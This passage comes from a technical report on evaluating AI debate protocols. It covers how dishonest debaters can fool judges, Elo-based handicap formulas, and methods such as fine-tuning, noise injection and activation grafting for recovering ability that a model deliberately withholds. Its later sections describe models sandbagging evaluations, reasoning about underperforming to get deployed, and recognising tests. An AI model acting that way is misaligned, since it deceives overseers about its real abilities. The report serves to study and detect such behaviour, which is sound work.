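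The name of the training method does not settle whether fine-tuning elicited a capability or created one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough examples can give a model behaviour it would never have produced itself, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the original model may only amplify what was there. Arnesen and colleagues used both methods. In the first stage, their small Llama model learned to copy GPT-4, a much stronger model, and may have picked up abilities it lacked. In the second, it learned only from its own speeches, with a penalty for drifting too far.

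A fine-tuned copy needn't represent the deployed model if the evaluator is testing whether a judge can be fooled, because the copy is then only a tool for attacking the judge. But if the evaluator wants to know how persuasive the deployed model is, the copy's rating instead measures how persuasive somebody could make that model with this much training. That is still worth knowing when users can fine-tune the model themselves. The evaluator should report the copy's rating beside the original's, with the fine-tuning method and the amount of data.

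Sampling can partly check whether the original model already had the fine-tuned copy's ability. If the original matches the copy when it submits the best of 32 drafts, it probably did. If it falls short, it may lack the ability or show it too rarely to appear in 32 drafts. A copy that doesn't improve is also hard to interpret. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found in 2026 that when the judge is weak, training is slower to recover performance that a model withholds.

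The test must also use stories that the fine-tuned copy was not trained on. If training and test questions share a story, the copy may simply have memorized which passages worked. Arnesen and colleagues removed test questions whose stories appeared in the training transcripts, and an evaluator should likewise split the material by story before training starts.

### When to stop

Self-play win rates can't show when to stop training, because they may stay level while both sides improve. The DeepMind researchers therefore ran debates between checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and slightly earlier and later ones. The critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training, and the solver about 40% of the way through. An evaluator who tracked only one combined rating could miss this difference.

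Judge accuracy is as poor a guide for fine-tuning debaters as it is for tuning their prompts, because it should fall if practice helps the dishonest debater overcome its honesty training.

A workable rule is to keep training as long as either side is getting better at persuading judges not used in training. The rule has four steps.

1. Set aside at least two judges from other developers, along with some questions that the debaters never train on.
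2. At regular checkpoints, run debates against a fixed set of earlier versions, with the sides swapped. Have every judge read the same transcripts.
3. Calculate separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers under each judge, as Khan and colleagues did in their tournament.
4. Stop when neither side's rating has risen under the held-out judges for two checkpoints in a row, and go back to the last checkpoint that brought a real gain.

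With 400 debates, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, or 35 rating points, so a smaller gain may be due to chance.

The held-out judges should vote independently. Adding more AI judges may not make their verdicts more reliable. When Carro and colleagues tried groups of three to seven, neither voting nor discussion made them significantly more accurate. In discussions among copies of one model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Weighted voting helped people, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3%. People are too slow and expensive to judge every checkpoint, but they can compare the chosen checkpoint with the original model at the end.

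Invented numbers show how the rule works. The table gives each side's gain in rating points over the original model.

| Checkpoint | Honest side, training judge | Honest side, held-out judges | Dishonest side, training judge | Dishonest side, held-out judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| 2 | 150 | 140 | 190 | 150 |
| 3 | 170 | 145 | 280 | 155 |
| 4 | 180 | 140 | 350 | 100 |

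The training judge's scores show the dishonest side still improving quickly at checkpoint 4. The held-out judges' scores show no real gain for either side after checkpoint 2, and by checkpoint 4 those judges rate the dishonest side as less convincing than before. The evaluator should stop training and use checkpoint 2.

Suppose the honest side led by 150 points under every judge before training, which corresponds to 70% accuracy. At checkpoint 2, it leads by 140 points under the held-out judges, or 69% accuracy. At checkpoint 4, it trails by 20 points under the training judge, or 47% accuracy. An evaluator would be wrong to report the 47% as a measure of how strong the dishonest case is in general, because most of the later gain works only on the training judge. But if that judge is going to decide real cases, the evaluator should also keep checkpoint 4 and report the 47% as a warning about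 that judge.

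## Measuring what unequal debaters do to the verdict

Prompting, sampling and fine-tuning rarely improve both debaters by the same amount. An evaluator who reports a judge's accuracy therefore needs to know how much that accuracy depends on one debater being better prepared than the other.

### How a handicap changes accuracy

The Elo formula gives a first estimate. Let A be the truth advantage, and let h be the honest side's handicap, meaning the rating points it loses through poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance. If the dishonest side argues at full strength,

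accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − h)/400)).

A negative h stands for a handicap on the dishonest side. The table assumes a truth advantage of 200 points.

| Handicap | Honest side's lead | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points on the dishonest side | 400 | 91% |
| None | 200 | 76% |
| 100 points on the honest side | 100 | 64% |
| 200 points on the honest side | 0 | 50% |
| 300 points on the honest side | −100 | 36% |

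A handicap of 200 points on the honest side cancels the truth advantage, and at 300 points the judge does worse than chance. A weak dishonest side makes the protocol look better than it is, and eliciting that side properly would remove 15 of the 91 points.

Each 100 points of handicap on the honest debater divides the odds of a correct verdict by about 1.8. The truth advantage equals the handicap at which the judge would do no better than chance, so it serves as a safety margin.

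An evaluator can also use the formula in reverse to measure a handicap:

h = A − 400 log₁₀(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the measured accuracy. Suppose accuracy is 76% when both sides have a tuned prompt and 64% when the honest side goes back to a plain one. The tuned prompt was then worth 100 points to the honest side.

### What a single rating leaves out

In the formula, equal handicaps cancel out, so accuracy stays at 76% however badly both sides argue. Khan and colleagues found otherwise when they gave human judges debates by weaker models. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, had an average rating of 141 across the AI judges. They compared it with Claude 2.1 with best-of-four, rated 79, and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16, rated −60. Human judges were less accurate with either weaker debater than in any experiment with GPT-4 models, even though neither side faced a stronger opponent.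 The truth advantage seems to shrink when both debaters are weak.

The questions differed between experiments, which may explain part of the drop. People's accuracy also did not follow the ratings. It was about the same with the two weaker debaters but clearly higher with GPT-4-Turbo, which was rated only 62 points above Claude 2.1. An evaluator therefore can't use AI judges' ratings in the formula to predict how accurate people will be.

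The formula also assumes that the honest side's lead is the same on every question. Suppose it leads by 600 points on half of the questions and trails by 200 on the other half. The judge is right on 97% of the first half and 24% of the second, or about 60% overall, which matches a uniform lead of about 75 points. From that lead, the formula predicts that a 200-point handicap would cut accuracy to 33%, but accuracy would fall only to 50%, because the judge would still get 91% of the easy half right. The overall average also doesn't show that the judge was already getting most of the hard half wrong before any handicap. Strength can also vary between questions for other reasons, such as whether the debater believes its answer. Carro and colleagues found that this effect was larger for some models than for others.

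The theoretical paper *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) helps explain when a single number is enough. In its model, each argument reveals one true fact, so debaters can mislead only by choosing which facts to reveal. The judge weighs each fact correctly but considers only a limited number of them.

When the facts are independent points for and against an answer, their effects add up:

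final log-odds = starting log-odds + evidence for − evidence against.

Elo ratings work the same way, since they are log-odds on a different scale. The handicap formula treats a weakness as a fixed loss to the debater's case, whatever the opponent does, and overlooking a fact causes this kind of loss.

On some questions, greater skill can't make up for having too few turns. Suppose an answer is correct only if five separate facts are all true, and the judge initially gives each a 50% chance. The honest side has to reveal all five, one per turn, while the dishonest side only has to avoid revealing any. After three turns, two facts remain unknown and the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 25%. After five turns, the probability is 100%.

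The paper also describes distracting evidence, where the dishonest side raises a problem that looks fatal and the honest side has to use a turn showing why it isn't. A dishonest debater who knows several such problems can use up the honest side's turns without being any better at the rest of the debate. A single rating would record this as greater overall strength, although giving the honest side more turns might remove the advantage.

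### Evidence from uneven debates

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* measures the effect of unequal debaters most directly, plotting judge accuracy against the difference in rating between the honest and dishonest debaters. Radhakrishnan concluded that accuracy was "quite seriously impacted" by these differences. The update's judge accuracies of 73% to 78% come only from self-play, so they apply only when the debaters are evenly matched.

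In one-round debates between versions of Claude 2, accuracy did not clearly change when both debaters became stronger together, so the balance between the sides apparently mattered more than their overall level. An evaluator with a limited budget might therefore do better to strengthen the weaker debater to match the stronger one than to improve both.

Training the judge for 50 steps also made its accuracy notably less dependent on the rating difference, though Radhakrishnan saw clear room for improvement. The handicap formula has no term for this effect, which would act like a reduction in every handicap.

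Khan and colleagues' error analysis gives an idea of how large a handicap can arise without anyone intending it. Their human judges made 953 decisions in the main test and got 161 wrong, which was 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. These were the most common faults in the debates:

| Fault | Share of wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest side used poor evidence | 67% |
| The honest side did not answer its opponent adequately | 26% |
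| The correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes | 26% |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| The correct answer was only implicit in the story | 14% |
| The debate was hard to follow | 9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a verdict could have several faults. The 67% applies only to debates, which, going by the reported error rates, account for roughly 60 of the 161 wrong verdicts. In consultancy, the usual fault was that the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

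If better evidence would have reversed all of those 67%, accuracy in debates would have been 96% instead of 88%. The difference corresponds to a handicap of about 200 Elo points for the honest side. This is an upper estimate, since some of those debates had other faults that might have led to the wrong verdict anyway.

Much of the handicap may have come from chance errors in individual debates. When Khan and colleagues combined several people's verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose to between 95% and 98%. They could not tell whether combining verdicts made up for mistakes by the judges or by the honest debaters. Either way, the questions themselves did not make most of the errors inevitable. The test had only 47 questions, though, so one or two that people consistently got wrong could shift the result by several points.

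No comparable figure exists for the dishonest side, so the 88% could also be too high because that side missed its best quotes.

### How often an unprepared liar wins

A small experiment from 2026 shows why a low win rate for the dishonest side is only weakly reassuring. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, along with 106 questions that required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, read the description and debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates of three rounds each.

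The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It did not have the description, but in some conditions it could submit a few factual claims to another model that had it and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest side won.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
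| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, but that sample is too small to rule out a true error rate of about 7%.

A few checks made both judges worse. When the larger judge went wrong after a check, it was usually because the fact-checker had rejected a true claim by the honest side. In one case, the judge asked whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description recorded the payment and mentioned no dispute, but the fact-checker answered "no". The smaller judge more often checked a claim by the dishonest side that was true but irrelevant, then trusted that side more. For the larger judge, two checks cut the honest side's lead from about 685 rating points to about 395, although the debaters' arguments were unchanged. An evaluator who saw only the verdicts might blame the honest debater for a weakness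 in the fact-checking.

Apart from sampling error, these win rates are a lower bound on what a well-elicited dishonest side could achieve against the same opponent and judge. The debaters were prompted but not fine-tuned, and they wrote only one draft per turn. A better-prepared debater could use the same arguments, and would have reason to replace them only with ones that win more often.

In *Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, a Manifund funding request for a follow-up experiment, the researchers expect best-of-N to produce more convincing wrong answers than a single draft. They also ask whether there are better malicious strategies than arguing for the wrong answer as convincingly as possible.

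Better elicitation of the dishonest side would raise its win rate much more when the judge is already unsure. If it added 100 points to that side's rating, the win rate would rise from 1.9% to about 3% with the larger judge and no checks, but from 26% to about 39% with the smaller judge and two checks.

The bound does not apply if the honest side improves too. That side was also elicited with only a prompt, and in Khan and colleagues' tournament the truth advantage grew when both sides sampled more drafts. Fully eliciting both sides could therefore lower the dishonest side's win rate. An evaluator can find out only by changing one side at a time.

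### The gap between the debaters and the judge

Both judges in the fictional-worlds experiment read the same debates, so the difference between the rows of the table comes from the judges' ability, not from a strength gap between the debaters. Studies of debate often vary the gap between the debaters and the judge while keeping the two debaters equal. Those results do not show what happens when one debater is stronger than the other.

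Khan and colleagues measured how much of the gap debate closes:

share recovered = (accuracy with debate − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with the full text − accuracy alone).

Debate raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy from 48% to 76%. Its accuracy was 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap. Stronger judges recovered a larger share of the gap with debate and a smaller share with consultancy.

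Elasky and colleagues found that a better judge reduced debate's advantage over consultancy. They took finished debates about programming problems and replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with the 122B version that had served as the debaters. Debate's lead fell from 0.140 to 0.033 on macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The lead shrank because the larger judge was better at assessing the solutions on its own, which raised its score in consultancy.

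The two results are compatible. Khan and colleagues hid the stories from the judge, so even an able judge needed the debaters for evidence, whereas Elasky and colleagues' judge could see the whole problem. When nothing was hidden, Kenton and colleagues saw little gain from debate, even with judges weaker than the debaters but not too weak. They suspect that developers' usual training prepares models to answer questions directly rather than to judge debates.

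Engels and colleagues measured the gap across a wider range of ability. They used thirteen models as debaters and judges, with 20 questions from each of four datasets. They took each model's general ability from its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models' answers, and then fitted separate ratings for debating and judging. On three datasets, judging ratings rose with general ability and debating ratings stayed flat. On the fourth, BoolQ, both were mostly flat.

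They consider this promising because it suggests that a good judge can withstand very persuasive debaters. But in each test the same model argued both sides, so a stronger debater model strengthened the honest and dishonest sides together. The line would be flat if those improvements cancelled out, so it does not show that a judge could withstand a dishonest side that had improved alone.

From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues estimated a 51.7% success rate for debate when the debaters' general ability is 400 points above the judge's. That is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks at random gets 50%. Their estimates for three other kinds of oversight, such as finding backdoors in code, were only 9.4% to 13.5%, but comparing these directly with the debate figure is misleading because random play almost never succeeds in those tests.

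The Manifund researchers ask whether failures depend on the size of the gap or on the judge's ability. If debating ratings are flat, failures should depend on the judge's ability and hardly on the debaters'. Carro and colleagues' 2026 comparison of human and AI judges also gives reason to doubt that the size of the gap is decisive.

Its debates covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose an answer before reading the debate and again afterwards.

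| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The researchers regard the gap as largest for people and small open-weight models such as Gemma, and smallest for commercial models. People improved while Gemma fell to chance, which suggests that the size of the gap is not all that matters.

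The contrast between people and AI judges is also partly due to their starting points, because people had more room to improve. The researchers had recruited similar numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic, while most of the AI judges already knew the answers. In another test, the researchers told half of the AI judges to hold a false belief, which brought the judges' starting accuracy close to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4's did not improve.

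This second test also has a weakness, since a model may just be following the instruction to believe something. Accuracy among the copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, which could reflect either stubbornness or obedience to the instruction.

More rounds do not reliably make up for a weak judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers expected a judge that could not solve the problems alone to rely more on the debaters, and their weakened judge benefited from an extra rebuttal. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell significantly after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's did not. Training may explain the difference, because the debaters who helped the weakened judge had practised their rebuttals and Khan and colleagues' debaters had not. An evaluator should test the number of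 rounds with the judge they plan to use.

### Filling a grid of accuracies

An evaluator can separate the effects of the two sides by varying each debater's elicitation independently and measuring judge accuracy for every combination. Using the same base model on both sides ensures that any strength gap comes from elicitation. The judge, questions, word limits and number of rounds should stay the same.

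Take three levels of elicitation: a plain prompt, a tuned prompt, and a tuned prompt with best-of-16. Suppose the truth advantage is 200 points with plain prompts. The tuned prompt adds 60 points to the honest side and 80 to the dishonest side, and best-of-16 brings the total gains to 130 and 180. The handicap formula then gives these accuracies:

| | Dishonest side: plain prompt | Dishonest side: tuned prompt | Dishonest side: best-of-16 |
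|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest side: plain prompt** | 76% | 67% | 53% |
| **Honest side: tuned prompt** | 82% | 74% | 61% |
| **Honest side: best-of-16** | 87% | 81% | 70% |

With the same model and judge, the full grid runs from 53% to 87%. An evaluator who always gave both sides the same elicitation would see only 76%, 74% and 70%, and might conclude that elicitation hardly matters.

The evaluator should report the worst credible cell, which depends on how strong the dishonest side and how weak the honest side could be in real use. If both sides will always use best-of-16 and the evaluator trusts the honest side to make a full effort, the figure to report is 70%. If the honest side might hold back, it could perform like a weaker row even with the best available settings, and the figure could be 53% or lower. Tests with models trained to sandbag can help the evaluator decide how weak an honest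 side to assume.

A cell's result is not credible if a fault in the experiment produced it. For instance, the honest side may score badly because a program cut off its arguments at the word limit. The evaluator should correct the fault and run the cell again. A dishonest strategy that works only because of one judge's quirks still counts if that judge will decide real cases.

The work can go in this order:

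1. Run the four corner cells, where each side has either the weakest or the strongest elicitation. If they barely differ, the cells between them are probably not worth the cost.
2. Fill in the rest of the grid with the same questions, so that differences between cells do not come from differences in difficulty.
3. Convert each accuracy into a rating lead and compare the rows. In the example, moving the honest side from a plain prompt to best-of-16 adds 130 points in every column.
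4. Run the worst credible cell again on new questions, and report that result with its margin of error.

The comparison in the third step tests whether a single rating is enough. If better elicitation added 130 points to the honest side against a plain-prompted opponent but only 20 against the best one, the honest side's new arguments would not be rebutting the stronger lies. The evaluator should then read those debates and rely on the measured cells rather than the formula.

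The second run is necessary because the lowest of nine noisy results is likely to be low partly by chance.

A full grid of nine pairings with 400 questions takes 3,600 debates. In a one-round format like Radhakrishnan's, the evaluator needs only three sets of arguments for each side and can combine them to fill the grid. Longer debates need new transcripts for each pairing because the sides reply to each other. Changing the judge takes less work because a new judge can read the existing transcripts, as in Elasky and colleagues' test. Using a separate grid for each judge separates the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of uneven debaters.

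*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* recommends measuring how much the result changes when the debaters speak in the opposite order. In its model, a large change under optimal play means the judge's final belief can be far from the truth. Real debaters don't play optimally, so a large change in one cell is only a warning, but an evaluator can check for it without an answer key.

Discarding verdicts that the judge was unsure about can raise accuracy. When Khan and colleagues kept only human verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, accuracy in ordinary debates rose to 94%, and 65% of the questions remained. But those debates were between equally elicited copies of one model. A more persuasive dishonest side could make people confident in wrong answers, so the gain may not carry over to a cell with unequal debaters, and the evaluator should measure confidence in each cell. An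 AI judge's confidence is even less dependable. GPT-4-Turbo remained over 98% confident in a quarter of the cases where it changed its verdict after the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

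## Recovering ability that a model deliberately withholds

An evaluator can't use prompting and sampling to decide how weak to assume the honest side is in the grid, because a sandbagging debater can ignore the prompt and leave its best argument out of every draft. Researchers have tried stronger methods on models they had made to underperform. They mostly used questions with an answer key, so the results only partly apply to debate.

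### Evidence that models sandbag

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that a language model could underperform selectively when told to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers used a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question) to instruct the model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. A control prompt lacked this instruction. With the first prompt, the model gave wrong answers to questions that it readily answered with the control prompt.

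In another 2024 experiment, Meinke and colleagues gave the model a reason to underperform instead of ordering it to. In the prompt, they gave it the goal of advancing mathematical research, then told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without this warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

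Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) object that when researchers train or instruct a model to sandbag, the result may show only that models "tend to follow user instructions where possible." They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which trainers unknowingly prompted the signs that impressed them. In their terms, van der Weij and colleagues measured a capability (what a model can do) rather than a propensity (what it tends to do without being asked).

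The objection applies less to the second experiment, where nobody told the model to fail, although the researchers still wrote both the goal and the threat into the prompt. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of an AISI report, states that models in AISI's own testing could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously.

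Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, looked for models that behave well only because they suspect someone is watching. None of the 13 open-weight models they tried did this reliably, so they prompted Kimi K2.6 to act like such a model. They gave it ordinary data-analysis questions, with a note that a high score would be treated as evidence that it could sabotage research.

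With the note, Kimi sandbagged on 43% of the questions. On most of the others, it doubted the note and answered properly. When it believed the note, it sandbagged about 95% of the time. After fine-tuning on invented documents that supported the note, it sandbagged on 96% of the questions. Without the note, it never sandbagged, before or after this training.

The prompt gave Kimi a motive to sandbag, so the experiment can't show that Kimi would do so on its own. But it does show how much sandbagging can depend on what a model believes about the test. If an evaluator sees little sandbagging, the model may lack a motive to sandbag, or it may not have believed the stakes were real.

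### Whether models recognise a test

To sandbag only during evaluations, a model has to recognise them. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

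A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In its audits, Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act on it, using tools that read a model's internal activity. An AI judge scored each transcript for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

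In earlier studies, researchers showed models a transcript and asked whether it came from an evaluation, and the models answered better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object that this doesn't show a model knows when it is itself being evaluated, just as a program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. The 2026 figures partly address this objection because they concern the model's own situation.

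In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models on simulated work inside an AI lab, and the models could not reliably tell the resulting transcripts from real use. However, AISI tested later models the same year, and all of them could tell its scenarios from real use when asked.

A debate is probably one of the easier tests for a model to detect, because the prompt describes a judge, an opponent and a word limit, which ordinary prompts rarely do. An evaluator should therefore assume that the debaters have detected the test.

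### Building a model whose full ability is known

If a model began to sandbag on its own, nobody would know how well it could have done. Researchers get round this by measuring a model's ability first and then making it underperform. They have three main ways to do so:

- A prompt tells the model to answer wrongly or gives it a reason to. The model itself does not change.
- A password lock trains the model to answer well only when the prompt contains a certain string of text. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced such models in 2024.
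- Reinforcement learning rewards wrong answers when the prompt suggests an evaluation, and right answers otherwise. There is no fixed password.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, built models of all three kinds. They trained the third kind on varied wordings of the evaluation cue and tested it on wordings it had not seen. It answered 85% of questions correctly without a cue and 4% with one, so it had apparently learned to respond to the idea of an evaluation rather than to a particular phrase.

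The password gives researchers a ceiling to measure against. The share of withheld ability that a method recovers is

share recovered = (a_after − a_locked) / (a_open − a_locked),

where a_locked is accuracy without the password, a_open is accuracy with it, and a_after is accuracy without it once the evaluator has applied the method. If a model scores 95% with the password and 15% without it, a method that raises the 15% to 75% has recovered three-quarters of the gap. The share can exceed 100% if the method also teaches the model something.

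The comparison fails if the password itself helps the model. Taylor and colleagues therefore ruled out passwords that contain hints about the task and counted a model as sandbagging only if the password raised its score by at least ten percentage points on some test.

The same study found that models that had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers were harder to detect than models that had learned from instructions to do badly. In debate, a sandbagger that argues like a mediocre debater would probably also attract less suspicion than one that argues absurdly.

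All of these models are stand-ins for models that sandbag because of their own goals, and Taylor and colleagues warn that ability may be easier to recover from a password-locked model than from one of those. A model with its own goals might be easier to catch if it writes down its plans, but it may not need to. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models in the same test was about six minutes.

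### Fine-tuning on a few correct answers

Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small number of correct demonstrations reliably recovered the ability of password-locked models. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) then compared several methods on the same kind of model. According to Le and colleagues' summary, prompting and fine-tuning could both recover withheld ability, but steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, could not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked.

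In those studies, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues removed that advantage with an auditing game. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. The other three were benign but could have odd habits meant to draw suspicion, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained the models.

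In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three benign models of sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune each model on up to sixteen correct answers from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model. It caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

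Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was enough to restore the full performance of every sandbagger. But the same training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been withholding ability.

This weakness matters less if the only goal is the strongest possible debate, because stronger arguments are useful whatever was suppressing them. A second, more important limit is that the demonstration had to come from the test on which the model was sandbagging. Training on other tests did not remove the sandbagging, and neither did training the model to stop refusing requests.

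### Changing the model's internal state

Noise injection, which Tice and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no correct answers to train on. It adds random noise to all of a model's weights to try to disrupt the suppression more than the ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* reports mixed results for models prompted to sandbag. On the exam-style dataset MMLU, noise raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 27% to 56% and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 17% to 41%, but slightly lowered that of GPT-OSS-20B. Noise hardly helped when training had built in the suppression. Le and colleagues found that it recovered between 0% and 3% of the gap on eleven password-locked models.

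Their own method, reference-grafting, makes a more precise change. At any layer, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space.

1. Record the activity on about 40 questions, with the password and without it.
2. Subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction v that separates the locked state from the unlocked one.
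3. Record t*, the average position of the unlocked state along v.
4. Run the model without the password. At a few selected layers, replace its position along v with t* and leave everything else alone.

In symbols, the activity h becomes

h′ = h − (h · v)v + t*v.

The same t* applies to every question, so the edit cannot give away an answer.

One of the locked models, a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, shows why it helps to set the position exactly. Its locked state was at −28 along v and its unlocked state at +68. When the researchers moved it gradually from one to the other, accuracy stayed low for more than half the way and then rose steeply around +31. Moving the position only to zero therefore left the model below the threshold. A nudge can also fall short of the threshold, which would explain why steering failed in *The Elicitation Game*.

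On the eleven locked models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Two pairs of recordings were enough for grafting to find a direction that recovered 97% on the two models where the researchers tried this. Grafting also recovered 95% or more on models that had learned to sandbag through reinforcement learning and had to answer with a single letter.

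It failed on circuit-broken models, a harder kind that *The Elicitation Game* introduced. Without the password, these models rescramble their internal activity at every step, which undoes a fixed edit. On Le and colleagues' version, grafting recovered nothing and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

The attention-head study looks for suppression in attention heads, the components that let a model relate one part of a text to another. The researchers recorded which heads' outputs varied together when a model answered properly and when it sandbagged. In all four models they tested, heads were less connected to their usual groups during sandbagging. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered some ability, and training small corrections to those heads recovered more. When a prompt made Mistral-24B sandbag on MMLU, the trained corrections raised accuracy from 24% to 71%,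 compared with 68% for full fine-tuning.

The same study also tested two password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. The table shows their accuracy after each method.

| Method | Locked Mistral, base version | Locked Mistral, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | 16% | 16% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28% | 18% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% |
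| Trained corrections to attention heads | 52% | 52% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% |

Fine-tuning did badly here, although it had recovered nearly all the withheld ability in Le and colleagues' models. This is possibly because the demonstrations came from MMLU, while Hofstätter and colleagues had locked these models on questions about hazardous knowledge. That would fit Taylor and colleagues' finding that demonstrations from the wrong test don't work. But the five examples in the prompt worked well, so if they also came from MMLU, the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

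The examples were also unreliable. When a prompt caused the sandbagging, five examples raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. An evaluator who doesn't know how a model's ability is being suppressed should therefore try several methods, keep the best result, and not treat one failure as proof that the ability is missing.

### What carries over to debate

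None of these recovery experiments used a debater. Most scored a model on whether it picked the right answer from a list, and in the code-writing tests, the model's program could be run to see whether it worked. A debater's argument can't be scored in either way, and this affects each recovery method differently.

Fine-tuning needs at least one good demonstration. In a debate about a short story, an evaluator who has read the story can find the decisive passage and write the argument. In the earlier example of a hole in a login function, the evaluator can't write the winning argument because they need the debater to find the hole. Taylor and colleagues got their demonstrations from a model stronger than the one they were testing. An evaluator testing the strongest available model has no stronger model to get demonstrations from.

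A weaker demonstration might still recover the ability. One example can't teach a model a whole subject, so the single example in Taylor and colleagues' game presumably worked by stopping the model from suppressing its ability, and an ordinary argument made in good faith might do the same. But if a sandbagging debater already imitates a weaker one, ordinary arguments look much like its own, and training on them could reinforce the sandbagging. The published experiments don't rule out either outcome.

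The evaluator could also train the debater on questions with known answers and hope that the effort carries over to the others. Taylor and colleagues failed to recover withheld ability using demonstrations from other tests, which counts against this plan. Grafting is more promising, because a direction that Le and colleagues found using grade-school science questions also recovered knowledge of hazardous biology. They conclude that the direction represents withholding in general, regardless of what the model is withholding.

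Grafting, however, needs a record of the model making a full effort, which in these experiments came from using the password. When Le and colleagues did without the password, recovery of hazardous knowledge fell to about 28%. Directions from models prompted to sandbag, an easier case, recovered almost nothing on password-locked models, so an evaluator cannot use those directions instead. Debates on harmless topics might show the debater at full effort, but the evaluator would then be comparing different topics as well as different levels of effort.

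Arguments are also much longer than the answers in most of these tests. When Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model sandbag in free-form text, the suppression was spread over many words. In three of four training runs, no graft recovered the ability without making the model less fluent. On a released circuit-broken model, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers scored only the chosen letter, but the generated text was often incoherent, and coherent recovery was only 35%. A judge needs coherent arguments, so an evaluator should count only the ability a model recovers in full speeches.

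Both grafting and the attention-head method also require access to a model's internal activity. Outside evaluators usually have that only for open-weight models.

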